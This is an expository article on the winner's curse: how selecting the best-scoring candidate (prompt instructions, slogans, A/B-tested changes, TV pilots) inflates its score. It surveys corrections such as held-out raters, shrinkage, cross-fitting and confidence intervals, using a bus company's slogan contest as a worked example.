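| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 questions | Excess score, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess score, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Sorting questions by type, 7 billion parameters | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
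| Sorting bank customers' messages, 1.5 billion parameters | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| School mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The excess is the final score minus accuracy on the 600 unused questions. On the bank messages, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy did not improve. A larger set always reduced the excess, but it clearly increased the gain in real accuracy only when the task was sorting questions by type.

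Most of the excess appeared early. With 16 questions, and adjusting for how easy each set was initially, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds four to ten, and 13.6 after that. Hu and Tang suggest that this is partly due to "lock-in". An instruction that wins through luck has an inflated score, and every later version has to beat that score on the same questions. The lucky winner is therefore hard to replace, which keeps out bad versions and perhaps some good ones. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

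Newer models and professional tools had the same problem. When a more recent model started from a competent instruction and used 16 questions, its reported gain at sorting questions was 14.8 points, but its accuracy on the unused questions fell by 1.5 points. Hu and Tang also tested two prompt optimizers, programs that search for better instructions. With 16 questions, GEPA's reported gain on the bank messages was 18.8 points, but its real gain was 1.2. MIPROv2's reported gain on the same task was 5 points, but the instructions it returned were 1.6 points worse than the original. Using more questions doubled MIPROv2's real gain at sorting questions but did not noticeably help GEPA, which could try far more instructions on the same budget when each trial was short.

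None of the three stricter rules for accepting changes in the main study improved on keeping whichever version scored better. One rule accepted a new instruction only if its improvement was statistically significant. With 16 questions, it rejected almost everything and lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain on the two question-sorting tests. Another rule used a pilot study of how much rewrites usually help, and ended 2.1 points behind on average. The last rule chose the best version on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points behind, though both this difference and the 2.1-point one could be due to chance. The last rule's final scores were still 10 to 18 points too high, probably because both halves had influenced the decision in every round.

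Hu and Tang removed the average bias from the reported gain by scoring the original and final instructions on 64 questions that the program had never used for selection. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2. They estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

### What carries over to a panel of people

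A test question is like a rater with tastes but no noise. The program scored each instruction once on each question and stored the result, so an instruction that happened to suit the 16 questions kept that advantage. Hu and Tang's findings therefore apply most directly to rater taste, since a panel can reduce its noise by rating again but can't remove the effect of its tastes that way.

These numbers do not apply to the bus company, because it has five ratings on a scale of ten, not 16 answers that are right or wrong, and its score inflation depends on its own variances. But the company should expect the winner's score to become less trustworthy with each revision, and should not expect a stricter rule for accepting revisions to fix this if the same people keep judging. It also needs enough unused raters, because a check that is right on average can still be far off in a single case.

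### Why large competitions suffer less

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why repeated use of the same data is harder to correct for than a single choice. If the company writes all its slogans before anyone rates them, it can calculate how much the best of sixteen will probably be overrated. But if it uses the ratings to write more slogans, the new ones are already partly fitted to the raters, and the calculation no longer holds.

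Their solution is to limit what the analyst learns from the held-out data. A program called Thresholdout compares a result on the working data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it gives the held-out result with random noise added. Each check reveals so little that the held-out data stays reliable through an enormous number of checks, as long as not too many find overfitting. The bus company can apply the same principle by asking its held-out raters for scores but not comments, because comments would help the language model write slogans for those particular people.

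However, scores alone can reveal a lot, as Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder*. They studied machine-learning competitions in which contestants repeatedly submit answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A contestant who knows none of the answers can submit random ones to a list of yes-or-no questions, keep the submissions that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. With 4,000 questions and a thousand random submissions, the combined entry would score about 61% on those questions but about 50% on any others.

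Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, which in one version is the standard error of the difference. With five raters, the margin between two of the bus company's slogans would be 1.1 points, so the company would miss many real improvements. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports that a weakness in the Ladder causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

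Researchers have disagreed about how often such overfitting happens in practice. Dwork and colleagues' earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of it. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an example from a contest on detecting the Higgs boson. A team that had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score led the public leaderboard but came eighth on the data that decided the final ranking.

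But Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that such cases are unusual (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019). They compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions, and saw little overfitting. Even among the leading entries, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and deliberately used the test data to choose their settings (*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, 2026). This inflated the scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

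These mild results have several possible explanations. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows that competing models tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions offer far fewer than a thousand independent chances to be lucky. Blum and Hardt point out that contestants who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

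The size of the test set probably matters most for a panel. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the standard error of its score is about half a percentage point with 10,000 questions and 11 points with 16. One exception in their study had about 4,000 test examples, but they regarded the test set as effectively very small because the examples were brain recordings from only seven people. The bus company's eighty ratings come from only five people, so the reassuring evidence from Kaggle does not apply to its panel.

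### Whether the winner suits only its own panel

New raters are also useful when the company selects only once, because they can show whether the winner appeals to anyone outside the panel. Two older studies of language models examined this kind of problem and got rather different results.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three collections of language questions written by paid workers. Researchers usually test a model on a random sample of the questions, so the same people wrote both the training and test questions. Geva and colleagues instead tested models on questions by writers whose work was not in the training data. In one collection, accuracy for all five groups of new writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample. In the other two, it fell in only about half of the cases.

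The new writers might have written harder questions. To check this, the researchers moved some of a writer's questions into the training data. In two of the collections, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the main problem had been the model's unfamiliarity with the writer's style. The writers did not rate outputs, so we can't infer much about rater panels from the size of the effect. But the study shows how a test can miss a model's dependence on particular people when those people also supply the test data.

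Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tested whether a model trained on some raters' preferences also suited others. They trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the preferences of about 40 contractors. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the contractors they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

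That loss is small, but it would probably be larger with a panel of five. Each reward model learned from about 32 people, whose individual tastes partly cancelled out, and the comparison with GPT-3 covered many different requests. The held-out contractors also came from the same agencies as the others, so any taste the two groups shared would not have shown up as a loss.

Many tests of preference models can still show only that a model predicts familiar raters' views on new texts, not that it predicts the views of new raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with 227 annotators and set aside 2,000 items for testing, but no annotators. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict individual annotators' answers, and its method ensures that every annotator also appears in the training data.

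### Dividing the raters before starting

A company that selects a slogan once and will never use the winning score doesn't need held-out raters. If it will publish the score, compare it with another slogan's, or revise the winner, it should randomly set some raters aside before anyone sees the candidates. If the most eager volunteers go into the panel instead, the two groups will differ for reasons unrelated to selection.

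Setting raters aside for a check reduces the expected gain only slightly. If ten passengers are available, using all ten to choose among sixteen slogans gives an expected gain of 1.53 points. Using five to choose and five to check gives 1.37 points, which is 0.16 less.

The held-out raters should rate all sixteen slogans, without knowing which one won, so that the company can compare the winner's lead over the average slogan in each group of raters. If they rated only the winner and gave it a 7, the company could not tell whether the slogan was worse than it had seemed or the new raters were stricter. With the bus company's variances, the winner's lead would average 2.27 points in the panel that chose it and 1.37 among the held-out raters. A drop of this size is normal and no reason to reject the slogan.

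If the slogan's lead nearly vanishes with held-out raters, it may have suited only its own panel, but with a small group this can easily happen by chance. The slogan on the buses is actually 0.7 points better than average. Five held-out raters could easily put its lead between −0.8 and 2.2 points, while twenty would usually put it between −0.1 and 1.5. Five raters are therefore enough to detect a very bad slogan, but too few to measure an ordinary gain.

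The company can test whether taste or noise caused the smaller lead by asking the original panel to rate the slogans again. If the lead stays about the same in the repeat ratings, taste is the likely cause.

If the company only wants the best slogan, it can reasonably combine both groups' ratings and choose again. But it then has a panel of ten and no held-out raters, and the new winner's score will be inflated by 0.50 points on average.

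### Leaving one rater out

A company that cannot find more raters can still roughly check for overfitting with the ratings it has. It leaves out one employee, chooses the winner from the other four employees' ratings, and looks at how the employee it left out rated that slogan.

Suppose the winning slogan averages 7.8 and the runner-up 7.6, and the dispatcher gave them a 9 and a 6. Without his ratings, the averages are 7.5 and 8.0, so the runner-up wins. If the dispatcher's average rating is 5, he rated the runner-up one point above his average, while the other four rated it 1.75 points above theirs. The company repeats this, leaving out each employee in turn, and averages how far the five left-out raters put the winner above their own average ratings. Given its variances, the company should expect a result of about 1.3 points, which is the expected gain from a panel of four.

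The company should not remove the dispatcher as a bad rater just because the result depends on him. In a close contest, leaving out almost any rater can change the winner. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured individual annotators' inconsistency and found that it varied continuously, with no separate group of bad annotators.

Leaving raters out also cannot reveal a taste that the whole office shares, because each employee will confirm the choice of the other four.

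### Rotating panels between rounds

If the company plans several rounds of revision, it can divide twenty passengers into four groups of five. The first group chooses among the original slogans, the second judges the first set of rewrites, and the third judges the next set. The fourth group sees no slogans until the end. Each group should also rate the current slogan alongside the rewrites, because an earlier panel's score reflects that panel's leniency, tastes and luck.

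Rotation can make bad revisions more likely to be accepted. In one small trial, Hu and Tang drew new test questions every round. Over three runs, the program changed its instruction 33 times, compared with 16 when it reused the same questions, and the real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. One likely reason is that most rewrites were harmful and no longer had to beat an inflated score for the current instruction. The runs with new questions also produced fewer usable rewrites, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

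A stricter rule for accepting a rewrite makes more sense with new raters than with a fixed panel. When Hu and Tang tested single decisions on 16 fresh questions, keeping whichever version scored better lowered accuracy by about half a point per decision, and requiring a larger improvement avoided this loss. For rewrites with independent errors, they derive a margin equal to the amount by which a typical rewrite is worse than the current version, multiplied by the error variance and divided by the variance of true quality.

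For the bus company's rewrites, the error variance with five raters is 0.31 and the variance of true quality is 0.25. If a typical rewrite is half a point worse than the current slogan, the top-scoring one should beat the slogan by at least 0.6 points before the company adopts it. If rewrites are as good as the current slogan on average, no margin is necessary. The company can estimate how a typical rewrite compares by checking the rewrites' average score against the current slogan's.

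The last group should judge only the final slogan and a few others for comparison. If the company dislikes the result, revises the slogan and asks the same group again, that group becomes another selection panel. If the same five raters scored four equally good finalists, the best score would be 0.8 points too high on average.

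## Correcting the winner's score

Companies that run websites face the winner's curse on a much larger scale than the bus company. They A/B test each change by showing the new version to randomly chosen users and the old version to others, then launch the changes that do best. Many add up the measured gains from a year's launches to decide which teams deserve more money. The total is usually too high because some of the changes were launched partly due to luck.

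Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, show that selection inflates estimated effects, using 1,026 experiments by one product team. They randomly split each experiment's users into two halves and selected the 168 experiments with a p-value below 0.1 in the first half. The estimated effects were generally smaller in the second half, which was not used for selection. They shrank more in small experiments than in large ones, and the biggest effects needed the least correction.

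### Correcting a year's total

In 2018 Minyong Lee and Milan Shen of Airbnb proposed a correction for such totals. Suppose a company launches a change if its measured effect exceeds a threshold c. If the true effect is μ and the standard error of the measurement is s, the experiment adds, on average,

s × φ((c − μ) / s)

to the overestimate, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The sum of this quantity over all the experiments, including those that led to no launch, is the expected overestimate of the total.

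The bell curve is highest in the middle, so an experiment adds most to the bias when its true effect is at the threshold and luck alone decides whether it launches. It adds almost nothing when its true effect is far below the threshold, because it rarely launches, or far above it, because it would launch anyway.

Suppose a company tests a hundred changes that have no effect, with a standard error of 1, and launches those that measure above 1.65. About five will launch, and their measured effects will total about 10.2, all of it error. The formula also gives 10.2 when it uses the true effects. The company doesn't know those, so Lee and Shen use the measured effects instead, which makes the correction less exact. In this example it would subtract 14.3 on average, which is too much. If all hundred true effects were exactly at the threshold, it would subtract 28.2, which is too little, since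 the overestimate would be 39.9. A real collection of experiments contains both kinds of change, so the two errors partly cancel.

The method requires a record of every experiment, including failures, and a launch rule that people followed. Deng and colleagues point out that it corrects the total for a group of launches, not the estimate for any one of them. The bus company has a single winner, so it needs a different method.

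### Shrinking the winner's lead

Shrinkage means multiplying the winner's lead over the average candidate by the reliability of the scores, which is 0.61 for the bus company's five raters. The expected lead of 2.27 points becomes 1.37, which is the expected selection gain. If disagreement among the raters can explain all the variance between the slogans' average scores, the reliability is zero, and the company has no evidence that any slogan is better than another.

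The slogan on the buses scored 1.8 points above the average of 6.0. The correction shrinks that lead to 1.1, for a corrected score of 7.1. The slogan's true quality is 6.7, so the correction removed about two-thirds of the overestimate. The correction is right on average, but a single corrected score is typically off by about 0.6 points. A score of 7.1, give or take 0.6, is a poor reason to replace an old slogan that passengers rated 7.0, so the company would probably have kept the old one and not paid to repaint the buses.

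The right factor is calculated from disagreement between people, but a company can easily calculate the wrong one by having the same five employees rate everything twice and using the correlation between the two sets of averages, a common measure of reliability. With the company's variances, this correlation is 0.88, which shrinks the expected lead only to 1.99. That lead is still inflated by 0.62 points because the employees liked the same slogans both times, so the correlation includes their taste as if it were quality.

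Even the right factor is uncertain when it is estimated from only sixteen slogans. If the variance of true quality were 0.5 instead of 1, the factor would be 0.43 and a lead of 2.27 would shrink to 0.99. If the variance were 1.5, the factor would be 0.70 and the lead would shrink to 1.58.

Shrinkage can change the order of the slogans only when they have different numbers of ratings. Suppose that, after adjusting for rater leniency, one slogan scores 2.5 points above average with two raters and another scores 1.8 points above average with ten. Their shrinkage factors are 0.38 and 0.75, which reduce their leads to 0.95 and 1.36 points, so the company should pick the second slogan.

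### Learning from past experiments

Online companies usually estimate the spread of true effects from earlier experiments. Deng and colleagues say this typically takes at least 50 to 100 experiments. The earlier experiments must also resemble the new one, and practitioners sometimes doubt that they do.

How well shrinkage works also depends on how the true effects are distributed. Ordinary shrinkage assumes a bell curve, but many changes to a website have no effect and a few have a very large one. In one of Deng and colleagues' simulations, nine changes in ten had no effect and the effects of the rest varied widely. Among the statistically significant results, the typical error without any correction was 2.40 units. Bell-curve shrinkage based on 100 past experiments raised it to 3.25, because it shrank the estimates of the few large effects too much. A method that modelled zero, modest and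 large effects separately lowered it to 1.56.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a simpler remedy that they developed at Meta. They multiply a measured effect d by

(d² + τ) / (d² + τ + 4s²)

where s is its standard error and τ is the variance of true effects, which they estimate from past experiments. The factor approaches 1 as d grows, so the method leaves very large effects almost alone and cuts small ones hard. With the bus company's figures, a lead of 1 point would shrink by more than half, to 0.43, but a lead of 2.27 would shrink only to 1.60. That is too little if true quality follows a bell curve. It may be closer to the truth if one slogan stands far apart from the other fifteen.

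Mudd and colleagues tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. The original estimates differed from the repeat results by an average of 1.280 thousandths. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this error to 1.121 thousandths, and the hybrid method reduced it to 1.012, 21% below the original error. The repeat results also contain errors, so even a perfect correction would not have matched them exactly.

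If the company shrinks the scores it used to select the winner, it doesn't need to adjust them further for having picked the winner. Mudd and colleagues give an example where this fails, in which a team tests a single change several times and then estimates its effect only from the tests the change passed. The bus company would make the same mistake if it showed one slogan to five panels and kept only the ratings from the most enthusiastic panel.

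A panel rarely has a history of past selections, so the other candidates in the batch have to take its place. Sixteen slogans give an imprecise estimate of the variance of true quality, but a company that chooses slogans regularly can keep all its ratings. After five similar contests it would have eighty slogans, and the standard error of the estimate would fall from about 0.6 to 0.27.

For companies with no history, Deng and colleagues suggest guessing what share of changes have any effect, then using the p-value to limit how much of the measured effect to believe. If one change in eight has an effect, a change with a p-value of 0.01 has at most a 53% chance of being one of them, so the company should roughly halve the measured effect. The rule suits a mature website, where 70% to 80% of changes may not move a measure such as revenue. Slogans are a poorer fit because passengers nearly always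 like one at least slightly better than another.

### New raters, alone or combined with the first panel

Collecting new ratings of the winner removes the selection bias and doesn't require an estimate of how much true quality varies. *Statistical Inference in Two-Stage Online Controlled Experiments with Treatment Selection and Validation* (Deng, Li and Guo, 2014) describes how Microsoft did this for its search engine, Bing. A screening stage compares up to about ten new versions with the existing one, and a validation stage then compares only the winner with the existing one.

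Experimenters traditionally reported the validation result alone. This is unbiased but wastes the data from the first stage, so researchers have proposed correcting the first result for selection and averaging it with the second. Combining the stages also makes a test more sensitive. In a simulation with ten equally good new versions, a test on the validation data alone detected a small improvement about 68% of the time, compared with 81% for a test on both stages.

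Combining the results this way requires the errors in the two stages to be unrelated. At Bing they are nearly unrelated, even when the same people take part in both stages, because each stage randomly reassigns who sees the new version. Someone who clicks on everything is as likely to land in one group as in the other. Only differences in how people react to the change itself can carry over, and the researchers calculate that the resulting correlation is below 0.01 in almost all experiments of practical interest. When they simulated an extreme case in which people's reactions to the change varied as much as the measurements themselves, the false-positive rate of their combined test rose from 5% to 12.3%.

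A reused panel is much closer to the extreme case, so the second stage needs new raters. If the bus company's five employees rate the winner again, their errors in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.69, because taste makes up 2.25 of the 3.25 points of error variance.

Suppose five passengers who took no part in the selection rate the sixteen slogans. The company can then estimate the winner's lead in several ways. The table gives each method's average overestimate and typical error (the square root of the average squared error). The last column covers the earlier case where taste shared within the office makes up half of the apparent variance in quality.

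| Estimate of the winner's lead | Average overestimate | Typical error | Average overestimate if the office shares a taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel, uncorrected | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| First panel, shrunk | 0 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| New raters only | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Plain average of both | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Average of both, shrunk | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

If the office is a fair sample of passengers, the shrunk score from the first panel is more accurate than the score from five new raters. A new panel would need nine raters to be more accurate. The best estimate averages all ten ratings of the winner and shrinks the result using the reliability of ten raters, which is 0.75.

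The last column shows why new raters are still preferable. Shrinkage corrects for tastes that differ among the employees but not for tastes they share. Of the scores in the table, only the one from the passengers alone is right on average in both cases.

### A range instead of a single number

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate. When the estimate is a winner's score, the interval contains the true score less than 95% of the time. Statisticians have two main ways to correct this.

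The first correction estimates the winner's true quality from its score, given that it had to beat the runner-up. Suppose the top slogan scores 7.8 and the runner-up 7.6. A slogan with a true quality near 7.8 would often have won by more than 0.2. One that needed a lot of luck to score above 7.6 would usually have done so only narrowly, so a narrow win lowers the estimate a lot. With the bus company's five raters, the estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low is 5.7, below the average of all sixteen slogans.

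The interval around such an estimate can be very wide when the leading candidates are close. In 2024, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey proposed a hybrid method that limits the interval's width by combining it with a second, more cautious interval. The hybrid estimate for this slogan is still only about 5.8. The method requires errors that follow a bell curve, with variances and correlations that the organiser knows or can estimate.

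Zrnic and Fithian's "zoom correction" starts with intervals wide enough to cover all the candidates at once, then narrows the winner's interval by disregarding candidates that were too far behind to have had a real chance of winning. If one candidate is far ahead, the result is close to an ordinary interval. The method needs a limit on how far each score is likely to be wrong, but the errors do not have to follow a bell curve or be independent.

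With five raters and sixteen slogans, the simple version of the method cannot disregard any slogan to narrow the lower end of the interval. A slogan would have to trail the winner by more than 9.5 points, and the largest possible gap on a scale from 1 to 10 is 9. The interval therefore extends 2.4 points either way, so the winner's observed lead of 1.8 points could reflect a true lead anywhere from −0.6 to 4.2. The method also lists the slogans that might truly be the best, and here the list would usually include all or nearly all sixteen. With thirty raters, the interval would extend at most 1 point either way.

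Shrinkage also gives a range, which for the slogan on the buses runs from −0.1 to 2.3. It is about half as wide as the zoom interval because the company assumes that true quality follows a bell curve whose spread it has estimated well. With only sixteen slogans to estimate the spread from, the company should treat the range as slightly too narrow.

All these methods assume the size of the error is known. If the company estimated it from the same employees' repeat ratings, the zoom interval would extend only 1.3 points either way, but it would describe only what those five employees like.

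### Which error the organiser wants to remove

The right correction depends on whether the corrected score should estimate the winner's true quality or that of the best candidate. Berman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias accordingly. Selective bias, or inflation, is the winner's score minus the winner's true quality. Global bias is the winner's score minus the best candidate's true quality. If the winning slogan scores 7.8 and has a true quality of 6.7, and the best of the sixteen has a true quality of 7.1, the selective bias is 1.1 and the global bias is 0.7. The difference between the two biases is always what Berman and colleagues call regret, the true quality lost by not choosing the best candidate, which is 0.4 here.

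The bus company wants to know how passengers will rate the slogan it is about to use, so it should remove the selective bias. The global bias matters more to someone asking how good the best slogan in the batch is, perhaps to decide whether the language model is worth paying for. A correction that gave 6.7 would be exactly right for the first purpose and 0.4 too low for the second.

Berman and colleagues compared about a dozen methods on seven targets. Six were the average error, the average squared error and the accuracy of the confidence interval for each of two kinds of bias, and the seventh was regret. Most of their simulations had two options and 20 to 100 people. No method was best on every target.

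When the options were equally good or nearly so, cross-fitting had the smallest average error. Cross-fitting divides the raters into two halves, chooses a winner with the first half and scores it with the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. When one option was far better than the other, the uncorrected score did best, because there was little bias to remove and every correction added some error. When the differences were moderate, shrinkage or no correction often had the lowest average squared error. No method had lower regret than picking the top scorer using everyone's data.

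The bus company's best slogan is typically about half a point better than the runner-up, while individual ratings of a slogan vary around its true quality with a standard deviation of 1.8. This is a small difference by the study's standards, and for such differences cross-fitting does well on average error and shrinkage often does well on squared error. An organiser with one slogan to announce probably cares more about squared error, since a method that is right on average over many contests can still be far off in a single one.

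With small panels, cross-fitting also underestimates the winner's gain on average, because each half of the panel chooses its own winner and chooses less well than the whole panel would. With ten raters, cross-fitting would report an expected lead of 1.37 points, while the winner chosen by all ten has an expected gain of 1.53. Leaving out one rater at a time reduces this problem, because nine raters choose almost as well as ten.

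A correction can also lead the organiser to a worse decision. Berman and colleagues warn that removing bias tends to make an estimate more variable, sometimes so variable that the experimenter can no longer tell whether the winner beats the version already in use. This is another reason to include the old slogan in the contest with the new ones.

### Why splitting the data may not help

Holding back some of the data for scoring removes the bias that comes from selecting and scoring on the same errors, but not an error that recurs in both parts of the data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large such an error can be when a statistical model predicts the results of untried decisions.

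In the simplest example, an outcome rises steadily with the size of a treatment until the treatment is nearly at its maximum, then drops to zero. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the drop starts at 99% of the maximum, the line is accurate overall, with a typical error of about 6% of the best outcome. But the line keeps rising after the drop, so the analyst picks the largest treatment and expects almost the best possible outcome, when the true outcome is zero. A second line fitted to separate data has the same slope and confirms the choice.

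Their larger example is programs that assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. The researchers simulated refugees whose employment rate no assignment method could raise, then applied a published method and evaluated it as its developers had, with a model's predictions. The evaluation showed gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%, so the earlier evaluations could have produced such figures without any gain. The real gains may still be genuine, and one of the teams has since established that its program helps, using a method that does not depend on a model's predictions. Of 55 comparable papers that the researchers found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 had relied on a model's predictions for evaluation.

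Bastani and colleagues exempt ordinary A/B tests from their criticism because the average result among people who saw a version is an unbiased estimate of its effect. A panel's average is also unbiased, but only as an estimate of what people like the panel think. If some of the company's office staff choose the slogan and others check it, both groups share the office's taste. If that taste accounts for half of the apparent variance in quality, five colleagues from the checking group would be expected to rate the winning slogan 1.37 points above average, while passengers would rate it only 0.69 above.

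The criticism applies more directly when a reward model does the scoring. A company might split its comparisons in half and train a model on each, using the first to pick the winner and the second to score it. If the training data lead both models to overrate long slogans, the first may pick a long slogan and the second will overrate it too. Only people can check the result, and they should come from the target audience.

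### An order of methods for five to thirty raters

Most of these methods come from companies with thousands of users per experiment, new users every day, and a long record of earlier experiments. With so many users, individual tastes average out. In a panel of five, each rater's taste makes up a fifth of the panel's, new raters must be paid or asked for a favour, and the only past data may be the results for the other fifteen slogans.

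The best method for a panel is therefore to ask new people from the target audience, because this depends least on history. With thirty raters available, the company can set ten aside before the selection. Choosing with twenty raters instead of thirty lowers the expected gain by only 0.04 points, from 1.68 to 1.64, and the other ten give a score for the winner with a typical error of 0.57. With fifteen raters, setting five aside lowers the expected gain by 0.07 points.

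If all the raters are a fair sample of the audience, the company should then average the two groups' ratings and shrink the result. If there is any doubt about the selection panel, it should report the new raters' score alone.

With only five raters and no prospect of more, the company should use all five to choose the winner, then shrink the winner's lead. It should calculate the shrinkage factor from how much the raters disagree with each other, never from how consistent each rater is with himself. The correction removes about 40% of the lead with five raters and would remove about 10% with thirty. The company can roughly check the result by leaving each rater out of the selection in turn. If the left-out raters give the winner a much smaller lead than the corrected one, the company should trust the smaller figure.

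A range should accompany the corrected score. The shrinkage range is more useful for a small panel, and the zoom interval is a sensible second check if an important decision depends on the result. The conditional and hybrid methods are a poor choice when the top two slogans are nearly tied, which is common with five raters.

Lee and Shen's correction and hybrid shrinkage can wait until the company has run enough contests to have a history. An organiser who can't make any of these corrections should announce the winning slogan without its score.

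## Testing the winner with its intended audience

Even a perfectly corrected score predicts only how passengers would rate the slogan if someone showed it to them and asked. But a slogan on a bus has to work on people who glimpse it in traffic and may see it every morning for a year. Television networks have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they show new series to test audiences before deciding which to broadcast.

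### How networks test pilots

A pilot is a sample episode of a proposed series. *Getting It On* (Brooks, 1983) describes how NBC tested pilots when Brooks was its director of program research. For *The A-Team*, about 400 Los Angeles residents watched in a theatre, each turning a knob to the right when they liked what they saw and to the left when they didn't. NBC normally preferred to send a pilot over unused cable channels around the country, so that people could watch at home. Afterwards, NBC asked them about the story, the setting and the actors as well as the whole show.

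A score means little by itself, so researchers ask the same questions about every television pilot and compare the answers with norms, the usual scores of earlier pilots. NBC classed each pilot's test result as strong, moderate or weak, and most results were weak.

Salem's *Inside the War Room* (2011) puts the usual test audience at 300 to 400 viewers. With the bus company's variances, using 400 raters instead of five would reduce the typical error in a slogan's average from 0.81 points to 0.09. Individual taste and noise can therefore explain few of the networks' mistakes, yet most new shows still fail. According to Next TV's *Inside TV's Secret Lab*, the networks announced 48 new shows for the 2013–14 season, and only 15 returned for a second season.

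### What a strong test has predicted

Brooks (1991), in *Uses and Misuses of Program Research*, reports that at one network, pilots that tested strongly were more than twice as likely to succeed as moderate ones, which did better than weak ones. He puts the usual success rate of new shows at around 25%. If moderate pilots succeeded at that rate, strong ones would succeed slightly more than half the time. Testing would then be well worth the money, but almost half of the strong pilots could still fail.

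Brooks ran research departments during these years, and he gives neither the numbers behind the comparison nor the network's name. Most of the other evidence also comes from people with an interest in testing. David Poltrack, the head of research at CBS, was showing off a new testing centre when he said, in TVWeek's *New CBS research site is no gamble* (2001), that in twenty years no show had drawn a larger share of the audience than his team estimated. He said the estimates were too high about 10% of the time. The other 90% can't all have been exactly right, so CBS must have counted near misses as correct or treated its estimates as upper limits.

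Alan Wurtzel, NBC's head of research, told Next TV in 2015 that a show will not work if its pilot scores below a certain level, but that a high score does not predict a hit, because nobody knows how good the next episodes will be or when the network will schedule them. Sternberg, who analysed audiences for the advertising company Magna Global and had no tests to defend, agreed that failures are easier to predict than hits. In Next TV's *But the Pilot Was Funny…*, he recalls that networks often called a show one of their highest-testing pilots ever, and that few of these shows lasted beyond a first season.

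The winner's curse helps explain this, even when the test audience is huge. Some pilots are better than the episodes that follow and some are worse, and the highest-scoring pilots tend to be better than their later episodes. Sternberg's example is *The Famous Teddy Z*, in which a hilarious string of events turns a mailroom worker into a top talent agent. People at the screening fell out of their seats laughing, but those events were over by the second episode.

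It is harder to check how often tests reject a series that would have been a hit, because a network that drops a pilot after a poor test never learns how the series would have done. If the network also gives the best time slots to the pilots that tested best, the tests will seem more accurate than they are.

No published independent study appears to compare pilots' test scores with their later audiences. *Predicting New TV Series Ratings from their Pilot Episode Scripts* (2016) notes that research on the ratings of new series had focused almost entirely on factors known only after the decision to broadcast. Salem, a former network executive, says the tests have a mixed predictive record.

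### The case of *Seinfeld*

The best-known failure of pilot testing is NBC's 1989 test of *Seinfeld* with about 400 households. Battaglio's *The Research Memo That Almost Killed Seinfeld* quotes the resulting memo: "No segment of the audience was eager to watch the show again." NBC rated the pilot weak and left it off the autumn schedule. One executive later cancelled a Bob Hope special to pay for four more episodes, and by about 1993 the series was among the five most popular on television.

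Preston Beckman, who headed NBC's ratings research at the time, told Battaglio that viewers had never seen anything like the show. He added that shows that tested poorly often got on the air but very rarely became big hits. Wurtzel calls the story an "urban myth" because he says the pilot had almost no relation to the later show. He is partly right, since the pilot came second in its time slot when NBC broadcast it in July 1989, and the show's great success came years later.

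Brooks warned in 1991 that most stories about shows that tested poorly and became hits are distorted or false. When producers use a poor test result to fix a show, its later success makes the test look wrong. Brooks writes that the *Wheel of Fortune* viewers eventually saw combined the strongest parts of two game shows its producer had tested, although the producer liked to tell interviewers that it had tested poorly. The police drama *Hill Street Blues* tested poorly overall, but its makers used the audience's comments to change the characters and the story before the first broadcast.

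### From small health studies to large trials

Health researchers can measure the drop from test to use more directly, because they sometimes publish both a pilot study and a larger trial of the same programme. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, found 39 such pairs among programmes to prevent or treat childhood obesity and looked for features that might have made the pilot unrealistically successful. In 19 pairs, unusually expert people ran the pilot. In 15, the pilot was shorter than the trial, and in 13 its staff had unusually generous support.

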